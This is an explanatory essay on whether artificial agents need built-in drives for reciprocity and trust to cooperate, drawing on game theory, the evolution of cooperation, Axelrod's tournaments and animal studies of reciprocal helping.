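# Do artificial agents need built-in drives for reciprocity, trust and truthfulness in order to cooperate?

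## What would it mean to build a drive to cooperate into an agent?

A social drive is a motive that makes an agent value helping, fairness, keeping promises or telling the truth for its own sake. Humans seem to have such drives, and other social animals may have simpler ones, because their ancestors lived in groups where individuals with such drives left more offspring. An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in pursuit of a goal. It has no such ancestors, so if it cooperates, the cause must be its design, its training or the situation in which it acts. The question is whether designers who want cooperative agents must deliberately give them social drives or can get cooperation another way.

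The question matters in practice because artificial agents now deal with one another on people's behalf. Many of them run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes such models negotiating contracts, procuring supplies and resolving disputes, and points to emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of the deal. Two agents may bargain over a price, share a budget, or pass on information the other cannot check. In each case, one agent can often gain at the other's expense by breaking a promise, taking more than its share or reporting something false.

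### The dilemma in numbers

Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none does. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cooperation among language models. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

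| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one more point either way, and the same holds for B. Two players who care only about their own points therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

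The same numbers describe an exchange of gifts. Give each player 1 point to start with, and let cooperating mean paying 1 so that the other receives 2. Write *a* = 1 if A cooperates and 0 if not, and *b* likewise for B:

A's payoff = 1 − *a* + 2*b*

Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, while a lone defector gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the victim gets 1 − 1 = 0. Within a single game, A always loses one point by helping and B gains two, so the pair's total rises by one. Biologists describe helping in the same way, as a loss to one animal and a gain to another. Whether an animal benefits from returning favours depends on the size of that loss and gain and on the chance of meeting again.

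With more than two players the dilemma becomes a public-goods game. Each of *n* players holds 1 point and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor α, and every player then receives an equal share, contributor or not. If *x* is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who does not, then

player *i*'s payoff = 1 − *xᵢ* + (α/*n*) × (number of contributors)

The dilemma requires α to lie between 1 and *n*, so that the group gains from every contribution but the contributor gets back less than the point it put in. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and α = 1.5, so each contributed point returns half a point to every player. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one keeps its point while the others contribute, the pot of 2 grows to 3, and the free-rider ends with 2: its own point plus a share of 1. The two contributors end with 1 each, the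 same as if nobody had contributed. With the same α, the temptation to free-ride is stronger in larger groups. Among thirty players, a contributor gets back only a twentieth of its point, although everyone would still end with 1.5 if all contributed.

Trust matters when one party must put itself in another's power. In a third game from Tewolde and colleagues, an investor has already placed $1 with a partner and decides whether to add $4 more. The partner's business quadruples whatever it holds, and the partner, who does not see the investor's decision, either splits the returns evenly or keeps them. If the investor adds the $4 and the partner shares, each ends up with $10. If the partner keeps the returns instead, the investor has nothing and the partner has $20. An investor who holds back the $4 is sure of having at least that much. Adding the $4 is therefore an act of trust, because the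 investor accepts the risk of exploitation in the expectation that the partner will cooperate. The partner could promise to share, but the promise is not binding and keeping the money still pays better. A partner who makes the promise only to draw out the investment is deceiving the investor.

### Motive and evolutionary function

There are two correct ways to explain why an animal helps. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) separates "ultimate" explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from "proximate" ones, which concern how it works. The ultimate explanation for why a bird feeds its chicks is that birds that did so left more descendants. The proximate explanation is that the sight of open beaks triggers feeding, which doesn't require the bird to have any interest in descendants.

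In the evolutionary account, biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Even an organism with no mind can show it, so it does not require an altruistic motive. Nor does an altruistic motive make behaviour biologically altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Parents may want their children to flourish for the children's own sake, but their care is not altruistic in the biologist's sense because it raises their own reproductive success.

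Philosophers also distinguish instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes that the bar on Main Street sells it, comes to want to go to Main Street. That second desire is instrumental, and it disappears if the bar closes. An ultimate desire doesn't depend on another desire in this way; the word "ultimate" has nothing to do with evolution here. An agent that cooperates instrumentally does so only while cooperating serves its other goals. If it also has a social drive, it has a reason to cooperate even when those other reasons have gone. A machine can have such a drive without feeling anything, because "motive" here means whatever its choices are organised to bring about.

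An experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter suggests that people do have motives of the second sort. Subjects in a public-goods game could pay out of their own pockets to punish those who had contributed nothing. About 84% did so at least once, although punishing brought them no material gain, and average contributions rose over time, whereas they normally fall (Vromen 2017, *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*). Economists who call this disposition strong reciprocity treat it as a preference in its own right. Vromen points out that such a preference explains only the motive for the behaviour. It doesn't explain how evolution could have produced a preference that costs its bearer money, and other researchers doubt that the preference exists.

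Many artificial agents acquire their behaviour through reward, so an agent may value others' welfare only because training rewarded it for doing so. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count such a desire as altruistic, though they accept that it has a taint of egoism. For the study of cooperation, this seems right. A trading partner needs to know whether the agent will keep its word when it no longer gains by doing so, and the origin of the motive matters only as evidence about that.

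### What the last round can tell

Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma ten times and never meet again. In the tenth round no later reward or punishment can follow, so a player that cares only about its own points defects. If both players expect this, nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, so such players defect in the ninth round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A player that values helping at more than the one point it loses by doing so has no such reason to defect.

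Last-round behaviour is therefore a natural test for distinguishing a social drive from instrumental cooperation. Human results are mixed, with cooperation in the final round typically settling between 10 and 20%, according to Affonso. Language models differ widely. Some cooperate to the end and others stop only in the last round, but neither result is secure evidence of a motive.

An agent may cooperate in the last round because it has not worked out what the ending implies. Affonso raises this possibility about the most cooperative models and acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule it out. An agent may also cooperate because it does not know that the round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a prisoner's dilemma of exactly fifteen rounds. The prompts gave the current round number but no hint of when play would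 stop, and the models cooperated at high rates to the end. A purely self-interested player could have done the same, because it could not have known that no more rounds would follow. An earlier version of the manuscript described the game as having an upper limit that the players knew, which would have made the same choices look like a departure from self-interest.

Defection in the last round is also ambiguous, because an agent with a drive to cooperate may still defect. An agent that values helping at half a point will not give up a whole point to help, and one that is willing to cooperate only with cooperators may expect the other player to defect. The test is most informative when the experimenter has announced which round is last, has checked separately that the agent can reason backwards from a known ending, and has varied how many points the agent gives up by cooperating.

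### Three senses of "built in"

Designers can try to build a social drive into an agent through its reward, its training or its instructions. These methods differ in what they change and who can undo them.

The obvious place to build a drive into a reinforcement learner is its reward, the numerical score that the program learns to increase by trying out actions. Designers can add an intrinsic reward to the one that the task gives. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers offers a very simple one that adds 1 for cooperating, which demonstrates trustworthiness, and subtracts 1 for defecting. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperation then scores 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defection scores 2 and 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Other intrinsic rewards depend on how the rest of the group is doing.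 *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) recounts how one of these produced cooperation early on in Clean Up, a simulated public-goods game, by penalising an agent whose average reward climbed too far above everyone else's. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), learning agents tended to settle into the pattern that was worse for the group, but they reached the better one more often when they were given a bonus only if both sides cooperated.

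A built-in drive to cooperate gives an agent a motive, not just information. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) tests this difference in a very simple simulated agent that works to keep its own internal state in balance. The agent did not help its partner when it could only register the partner's need, but it did when the experimenters wired that need into the agent's own self-regulation. The result holds for one small architecture, but it is evidence against the idea that an agent will help others if it understands them well enough.

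A disposition acquired in training is harder to identify, because it is stored in the model's internal parameters and not as a separate term that anyone could read. Developers can fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards, so that it tends towards fairness or honesty in situations nobody listed in advance. Such a tendency can also arise unintentionally. Across 25 language models, Affonso found that the developer's identity explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation did, and concluded that the training process shapes the disposition. That inference is plausible but indirect, because Affonso compared finished models and did not vary their training.

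An instruction in the prompt, the text that a model receives at the start of a task, is the easiest method to apply and to reverse. One user can tell a model to be generous, and the next can tell it to be ruthless. Such an instruction may not give the model a social drive, since the model may be fair only because it was told to be. The same doubt applies to selfish behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and nearly all the recent ones defected in one-shot dilemmas. This is good evidence of how they play under that instruction, but weak evidence of how they would play without it.

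### The argument for built-in drives

The case for supplying social drives has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others.

1. Animals cooperate partly because evolution gave them dispositions to help, to return favours and to signal honestly.
2. An agent without such dispositions will free-ride or deceive wherever that pays.
3. Artificial agents do not inherit these dispositions.
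4. So designers who want artificial agents to cooperate must supply them.

The word "partly" in premise 1 is important. To the extent that animals cooperate because they benefit immediately, machines could do so too, without any special motive.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for an agent that maximises its own payoff. In Kuipers's strong version, an agent will choose actions that exploit its partners' vulnerability if the quantity it maximises takes no account of trust, cooperation or the welfare of society. His earlier article *How Can We Trust a Robot?* adds that this exploitation destroys the trust on which later cooperation depends. But the premise doesn't specify how often cheating raises the agent's payoff, which depends on the chance of meeting again, how widely reputations spread and the penalties in force.

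Premise 3 is clearly true of genes but less clearly true of language models, because they learn from the writing of people who have these dispositions.

In support of premise 4, Kuipers argues that attempts to derive cooperation from repeated play have proved fragile, with different results for finite and infinite sequences of games, and that trustworthiness must therefore be an explicit part of what the agent maximises. He expects the objection that his extra points turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, and replies that this is their purpose, since a model that leads to so poor an outcome was probably the wrong one. This is fair advice to designers, but it does not establish the "must", because the altered payoffs show only that a strong enough drive is sufficient for cooperation, and something else might be sufficient too. They also obscure the fact that an agent with this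 drive cooperates even with a persistent defector, scoring 0 in the original points every time while the defector scores 3.

Three positions reject the conclusion that artificial agents need built-in social drives. The first is that incentives are enough. Tewolde and colleagues pursue this idea with "morality-agnostic" arrangements, such as repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts, which can make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish agent. The second is that ordinary learning, or training on human text, already produces the dispositions, so nobody needs to add them deliberately. The third is that such drives are the wrong thing to build, because a system with no goals of its own would have no selfishness for them to restrain. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives this position some support when she calls it a mistake to think that intelligence implies agency.

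## How can natural selection favour an animal that helps others?

Helping reduces the number of offspring an animal can expect to have, while the benefit goes to another animal that may never help anyone. In a population where some animals help whomever they meet and the rest never help, both kinds receive the same amount of help on average, but only the helpers lose offspring by giving it. The free-riders therefore leave more offspring, and their share of the population grows until no helpers are left, even though a population of helpers would have had more offspring than a population of free-riders. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) concludes that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism is at work. Kinship, returned favours and reputation can each favour helping by directing more of the benefit to animals that are themselves disposed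 to help.

An act of help gives the recipient *b* more offspring and leaves the helper with *c* fewer. In the exchange of gifts between A and B, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

### Helping relatives

Relatives often carry copies of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what this implies for helping in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). Suppose that a gene makes its bearer help a relative. The helper loses *c* offspring and the relative gains *b*, but the relative carries a copy of the gene through their common ancestors only with some probability *r*, their relatedness. On average, helping therefore produces more copies of the gene than it loses if

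*rb* > *c*

Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. The more distant the relative, the larger the benefit has to be.

| Recipient | Relatedness *r* | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically identical individual | 1 | 1 × cost |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 2 × cost |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 4 × cost |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 8 × cost |
| Unrelated individual | 0 | no benefit is enough |

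If helping adds twice as much to the recipient's fitness as it takes from the helper's, selection favours it only when their relatedness exceeds one half. Full siblings are related by exactly one half, so selection neither favours nor opposes helping a sibling in this case, and it opposes helping a half-sibling. Hamilton wrote that an animal in his model would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not to save just one. The rule also limits selfishness. Selection opposes taking something from a sibling unless the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses.

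Hamilton's argument covers parental care as a special case, since parents and children are as closely related as full siblings. It may also explain some alarm calls. A bird that calls when it sees a predator probably runs a small extra risk, while a neighbour that had not noticed the danger gains much more, so selection can favour calling even if the two birds are not close relatives.

An animal does not have to calculate relatedness to follow the rule. In his companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton suggests that it could be more generous near its home, where its neighbours are more likely to be kin. He also cites observations of herring gulls, which accept strange chicks placed in the nest in the first few days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week. By then the chicks have begun to wander, so a parent that could not tell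 them apart might waste food on a neighbour's young. Hamilton concludes that animals will *seem* to value their neighbours' reproductive success in proportion to relatedness, but the theory predicts only their behaviour and leaves their motives open.

Hamilton's mathematics assumes random mating and slow selection, and he called his general statement of the principle "unrigorous". The larger limitation for a theory of cooperation is that *r* is zero between unrelated animals (the bottom row of the table), so the rule cannot explain why one would help another, however much the recipient would gain.

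### Returning favours

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation for help between unrelated animals in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). His example is a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. If someone does, there is a one-in-twenty chance that both will drown, and otherwise both survive. If this happens only once, the rescuer takes a risk for nothing. But if the two later change places and the favour is returned, both are much better off, because each has replaced a one-in-two risk of dying with two one-in-twenty risks, or about one in ten altogether.

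The exchange works because the recipient gains more from the help than the giver loses by providing it. But unlike in an ordinary swap, the return comes later, so the man who was saved can refuse to help when his rescuer is drowning. Trivers therefore expected reciprocal altruism to evolve where the same individuals meet often and frequently switch between giving and receiving help, which is more likely if they live long and stay in one place. They must also have some way, not necessarily conscious, of withholding help from those who do not return it, because help given regardless of the recipient's past behaviour would again benefit free-riders as much as helpers.

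Reciprocal altruism is not altruism in the strict biological sense, because the helper loses at first but leaves more offspring over its lifetime than if it had refused. Help under Hamilton's rule can be altruistic in this sense, because the helper may never recover its loss and the gain may go entirely to its relatives. Trivers also described emotions that might sustain reciprocal exchanges, but his theory of selection does not depend on them.

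### Why tit for tat resists constant defection

The simplest strategy for returning favours is tit for tat, in which a player helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Suppose two players decide at the same time whether to help each other, and after every round they meet again with probability *w*. They never know whether a round is the last, so backward induction has no final round to start from.

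Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, and each gains *b* − *c* per round. The second round takes place with probability *w*, the third with probability *w*², and so on. Each player's expected total is

(*b* − *c*)(1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)

Now let a player that always defects meet a tit-for-tat player. It gains *b* in the first round, when its partner helps, and nothing afterwards, because its partner copies its defection. Its total is *b*. In a population of tit-for-tat players, the defector therefore does worse than everyone else if

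(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

*w* > *c*/*b*

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the chance of another meeting must exceed one half. If it is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player can expect 10 points against another tit-for-tat player, while a defector facing the same opponent gets 2. If it is 0.4, the tit-for-tat player can expect only about 1.7, and the defector still gets 2. A player that defects every other round also does worse than tit for tat whenever *w* exceeds *c*/*b*.

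The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, which can be written *r* > *c*/*b*. Hamilton's rule requires the benefit to reach a copy of the helper's gene with high enough probability, whereas here the benefit has to come back to the helper itself.

But a strategy that resists defectors once it is common may still be unable to get started among them. A lone tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors loses *c* in its first round with each partner and never gets anything back. It needs others like itself. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives the share of the population that tit-for-tat players must exceed before their number grows:

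*c*(1 − *w*) / *w*(*b* − *c*)

With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a 0.9 chance of meeting again, this share is one ninth. With a 0.99 chance, it is about 1%. Below this share, the players lose more to defectors than they gain from one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this problem in a 1981 article, *The Evolution of Cooperation*. A small cluster of these players can succeed even in a population of defectors if its members meet one another more often than they would by chance. Relatives living side by side could have formed the first such cluster.

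Nothing in these calculations requires a player to want to help. Sigmund's players are simple automata that follow fixed rules.

### Axelrod's tournaments

To see which strategies would do well against opponents more sophisticated than constant defection, Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) describes the set-up. The first tournament had fourteen entries, and Axelrod added a program that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit for tat had the highest score, although it was the simplest program submitted.

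Axelrod then held a second tournament with 62 entries, which he reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the results of the first tournament and could design programs to exploit what had worked there.

A tit-for-tat player can never finish a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It won on total points because it reached mutual cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs got stuck in long runs of defection with each other. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), his book on the tournaments, Axelrod attributes its success to a combination of traits: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it resumed cooperating as soon as its partner did, and its behaviour was easy for others to recognise. Never defecting first mattered a great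 deal, as the eight highest-scoring programs in the first tournament all had this trait and none of the others did.

When the chance of another meeting is high, no strategy, including tit for tat, is best against every partner. A player does best by always defecting against a partner that helps unconditionally, but by always cooperating with one that never forgives a defection. The tournament results also depended on which programs entered. Axelrod found that a more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. When someone submitted it to the second, it came 24th because some of the new programs took advantage of its leniency.

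Axelrod also used the second tournament's entries to imitate natural selection, making each program's share of the next generation depend on its score in the current one. Programs that relied on easily exploited opponents did well at first, then declined as those opponents disappeared. Tit for tat, which did not rely on exploiting others, became the most common strategy. In his *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), Axelrod wrote that stable reciprocity requires a long enough "shadow of the future".

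### One mistake and how to repair it

Animals make mistakes, and tit for tat handles them badly. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and in round 2 A means to help but fails.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | helps | defects by mistake | helps | defects | helps |
| **B** | helps | helps | defects | helps | defects |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier help. In round 4, A defects and B helps, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. Each player now gains *b* in one round and loses *c* in the next, so its average gain is half what it would be with steady cooperation. A second mistake might restore cooperation or leave both players defecting.

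A player can break the cycle by sometimes helping a partner that has just defected. If the player due to retaliate helps instead, both players help in that round and go on helping. A player that forgives one defection in three will usually end the feud within a few rounds. Sigmund points out that the forgiveness must be random, because a partner could exploit a regular pattern.

Forgiveness must also have a limit. Let *g* be the probability of forgiving a defection, and take *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, so that two players can expect ten rounds together. A constant defector gains 2 in the first round and an average of 2*g* in each of the nine that follow, or 2 + 18*g* in all. Two forgiving players that make no mistakes get 10 each. The defector therefore does worse than they do only if *g* is less than 4/9. If a population forgives more often than that, free-riders can spread in it again.

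Other strategies recover from mistakes by taking into account who defected first. A player of "contrite tit for tat" that defects by mistake keeps cooperating while the other player retaliates once, after which both cooperate. This works if both players know who defected. If one wrongly believes that the other defected, they will keep punishing each other, each believing that it is justified.

In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund let randomly chosen strategies compete over many generations in a computer model and found another successful one, which they called Pavlov. A Pavlov player repeats its last move if it did well and changes it if it did badly. After a mistake, two Pavlov players both defect for one round, do badly, and return to cooperation together. Pavlov players cannot spread among constant defectors, which exploit them in every second round, so a strategy like tit for tat has to reduce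 the number of defectors first. Pavlov players also exploit unconditional helpers, which protects cooperation by keeping those helpers from becoming common. In a population of tit-for-tat players that make no mistakes, unconditional helpers do as well as everyone else, so their number can drift upwards until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit and spread. A Pavlov population resists defectors only if the cost of helping is less than half the benefit, so it just fails to resist them when the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2.

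### Helping those with a good reputation

Two animals that never meet again cannot repay each other, but a third party might reward the helper. Trivers mentioned this possibility in 1971. The biologist Richard Alexander later developed it as indirect reciprocity, which he considered the basis of human moral systems. Nowak and Sigmund modelled it in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). Each player in their model had a public score that rose when the player helped and fell when it refused. Selection could favour players that helped only those with a high enough score, even when two players were very unlikely to meet twice.

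The condition concerns how much players know about one another. Suppose that nearly everyone helps except when they know that the recipient is a free-rider, and let *q* be the probability of knowing a given recipient's reputation. A helper in this population receives *b* for every *c* it pays, and so gains *b* − *c*. A free-rider pays nothing but receives help only from those who do not know its reputation, and so gains (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping does better if

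*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*

If helping has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, natural selection can favour it only if players know their partner's reputation more than half the time. In this condition, the chance of knowing a partner's past replaces the chance of meeting that partner again.

With a simple score, a player that refuses to help a free-rider lowers its own score, and others may then refuse to help it, even though such refusals keep free-riding in check. One way to distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones is to give each player a "standing", which it loses if it refuses to help a player in good standing but keeps if it refuses one in bad standing. An observer then has to know the reputation of the player who asked for help as well as what the other player did. Any such system also rewards an animal that can hide its past or appear more generous than it is.

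### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

In a two-player game, a player can withhold help from a partner who didn't help without hurting anyone else. In a public-goods game, a member who stops contributing because of one free-rider also reduces what the other contributors receive, and they may respond by withholding their own contributions.

The closest equivalent of tit for tat in a group is to contribute only if everyone else contributed last time. In the public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, each member gains half a point per round if everyone contributes, compared with if nobody does. A member who withholds its point gains 1 point in a group of three, or 1.45 points in a group of thirty, but only once, because cooperation then ends. For continued contribution to bring a larger total gain than withholding, the chance of another round must exceed one half in the smaller group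 and about two thirds in the larger.

That increase is modest, and mistakes do much more damage. If each member accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, at least one member fails in about 2% of rounds in a pair and in 26% of rounds in a group of thirty. A group that stops cooperating after every failure will spend little time cooperating. If it tolerates a few failures, a few members could deliberately free-ride without losing anything.

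Reciprocity is also harder to establish in a large group. Suppose that nine animals in ten follow the conditional rule. A conditional cooperator meeting one other animal has a 90% chance of finding that it follows the same rule, but in a group of thirty the chance that all the other members do is about 5%. Pairwise exchange is harder in a larger population too, because any two animals are likely to meet less often and to know less about each other's past, which lowers both *w* and *q*.

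### Punishing free-riders, and who pays for it

Punishment can solve part of this problem because it falls only on the free-rider. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) describes an experiment in which students paid to punish free-riders. The 240 students played in groups of four, and each received 20 units of money per round. Each unit a member contributed to a common project returned 0.4 units to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor lost 0.6. The students played six rounds with punishment and six without. When punishment was possible, they saw what the others had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one unit and the punished member three.

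Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that no two students met twice, and nobody learned how the others had behaved in earlier rounds. A student who punished a free-rider therefore could not benefit if the free-rider later contributed more, or build a reputation for toughness. The students still punished, and about three quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. By the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students were contributing at least 15 of their 20 units.

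The threat worked because punishment could take away more than a student gained by free-riding. A student who kept all 20 units gained 12, which four punishment points cancelled. Five points made free-riding a loss and cost the punishers only five units in total.

Paying those five units raises the original puzzle again. Suppose that the same four people stay together, that one of them pays for all five points, and that the free-rider contributes everything in the next round. Each of the other three then gains 8 units, but the punisher's net gain is only 3 because of the 5 spent on punishment. The two who didn't punish are second-order free-riders, because they contribute to the common project but not to the punishment that protects it. If such differences affect the number of offspring, selection favours contributors that never punish over contributors that do. As the punishers disappear,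 ordinary free-riding becomes advantageous again. Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem, since whoever does it also bears a loss.

The disadvantage shrinks only once punishment has made free-riders scarce, because punishers then rarely have anyone to punish. The anthropologists Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd proposed a sanction that is less of a burden to impose in *Indirect Reciprocity Can Stabilize Cooperation Without the Second-Order Free Rider Problem* (2004). In their model, members of a group also help one another individually, and they refuse this help to anyone who did not contribute to the common project. Members who refuse keep what they would have given, so they gain nothing by leaving the refusal to others, as long as refusing a free-rider does not harm their own reputation. The solution therefore depends on members knowing who contributed, which is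 less likely in a large group.

*Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) examines how a disposition to punish others could have spread genetically when it harms the punisher but benefits the group. In its model, punishers can become common in a population that starts with none, under conditions that may resemble those of early human history, though in one simulation a fifth of the population still did not reciprocate. Explanations of this kind usually rely on competition between groups, in which a group with more punishers can outlast its rivals even though each punisher does worse than the group members who leave the punishing to others.

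## Do animals return favours, and what moves them to do it?

Natural selection can favour reciprocity, but that does not mean animals return favours. To show that they do, biologists need evidence that an animal's help depends on how the recipient treated it earlier. Such evidence is hard to get because animals that help each other are often relatives, or spend so much time together that each has many chances to help the other.

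### Vampire bats

A common vampire bat drinks only blood and starves after about 70 hours without a meal. A bat that has failed to feed often gets blood from a roost-mate, which regurgitates part of its own meal. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing among wild bats depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity for repayment. Carter (2015), in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, reports that 77 of the 110 donations Wilkinson observed went to offspring. Wilkinson also kept unrelated bats in captivity, where a bat that had received blood fed its donor on four of six possible occasions. This was more often than chance would predict, but the sample was very small.

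Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, studied a captive colony of related and unrelated bats. The bats had all lived together for more than two years, so differences in familiarity could not explain who fed whom. In each trial, the researchers kept one bat without food for 24 hours, returned it to its well-fed companions and filmed them for two hours. They tested 20 bats in 52 trials, and companions fed the hungry bat in 48 of them. On average, nearly four companions fed it, and it regained about a fifth of the weight it had lost.

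The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that bat. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected by chance. Donors started 62% of the exchanges, not counting those between mothers and offspring, which suggests that they weren't simply giving in to pestering by hungry bats, as some biologists had proposed.

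These results are correlations, so they do not show that a bat gives *because* it has received. Carter tested this with seven pairs of females that had shared food before. On three occasions over three weeks, he prevented a hungry bat's usual donor from feeding it, either by removing the donor or by keeping it hungry too. The pairs went on sharing much as before, whereas a strict tit-for-tat player would have withheld food after a missed donation. This counts against the idea that bats keep a strict account of each meal, but it is weaker evidence about unrelated bats, because four of the seven pairs were mothers and adult daughters, which have reasons to help each other even without repayment.

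*Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* (2024) found that how two bats treated each other in the first six hours after meeting as strangers did not strongly predict whether they would later groom and feed each other.

### Starlings that change places

Among superb starlings in Kenya, helpers feed a breeding pair's chicks and guard the nest. In most species with such helpers, a helper may become a breeder but does not go back to helping, so adults have no chance to repay one another. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, followed nine groups of starlings for 20 years and found that breeders can return to helping. Of 329 birds whose whole lives they could trace, 73% changed roles more than once.

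The researchers could have observed help going both ways in 528 pairs of helpers and breeders, and they did in 142 (27%). The gap between giving and receiving help averaged 272 days, about two breeding seasons. Birds in these pairs helped at 3.4 times the rate of birds in other pairs, or 2.7 times after accounting for relatedness.

The pattern came mainly from starlings that had joined the group from elsewhere. Females born in a group never bred there, so nobody could repay them by helping at their nests. Yet 55% of the help that the researchers saw them give went to non-relatives, which this kind of reciprocity cannot explain. These females may benefit because starlings in larger groups survive better, which gives each member a reason to help raise any chick in the group. But the benefit of larger groups can't be the whole explanation for helping, because starlings favoured particular unrelated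 breeders much more than if they had chosen at random within the group.

Earl and colleagues did not manipulate the birds' behaviour, so they could not show that receiving help caused a bird to return it. Their data also show why shorter field studies might miss reciprocity. The preference for relatives was clear after three breeding seasons, but the evidence for reciprocal helping took at least 27 to emerge.

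### Experiments with rats, dogs and flycatchers

Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024), in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, controlled which rats gave help. They shut a female rat in a transparent tube and let her meet two cage-mates, one at a time. One cage-mate could open the door, and the two rats then pulled a tray of oats towards the cage together. The door would not open for the other cage-mate, which pulled in oats for itself while the trapped rat watched. Three hours later, all three rats were free in a cage with a tray that took two rats to pull. The 19 rats tested this way made 48% more joint pulls with the partner that had freed them than with the other.

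In a separate test, rats pulled no more often with a full sister than with an unrelated cage-mate. Only nine rats took part, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference for kin.

The main result also has more than one interpretation. The helpful partner had not only freed the trapped rat but also shared food and spent more time with her. Engelhardt and colleagues found that the number of earlier joint pulls did not predict the number of later ones, which suggests that the rescue itself mattered, but they acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate its effect from that of the other contact. Both rats got oats from each joint pull, so the freed rat was choosing a partner for a task that rewarded her immediately, and she did not have to give anything up to return the favour.

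In contrast, *Do pet dogs reciprocate the receipt of food* (McGetrick, Fux and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that pet dogs return favours. Each of 24 subjects met a helpful dog, which pressed a button that gave the subject food, and on another day an unhelpful dog, which never pressed it. Later each day, the subject had 20 chances to press the button for the dog it had just met. Subjects pressed no more often for helpful partners than for unhelpful ones, whether or not the two dogs already knew each other.

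But the pet dogs also pressed just as often when the next enclosure was empty or the dispenser was switched off. They were probably not trying to feed anyone, and if so, the experiment could not have shown whether they tend to return favours. Military dogs had returned food in two earlier studies, but only after 14 to 19 days of training with two sessions a day, whereas the pet dogs had at most three sessions of about 45 minutes. The military dogs had also practised swapping roles with a partner, as had the rats, which took turns freeing each other during training. Both species can evidently learn to exchange help, but these experiments are weaker evidence that they would do so without training.

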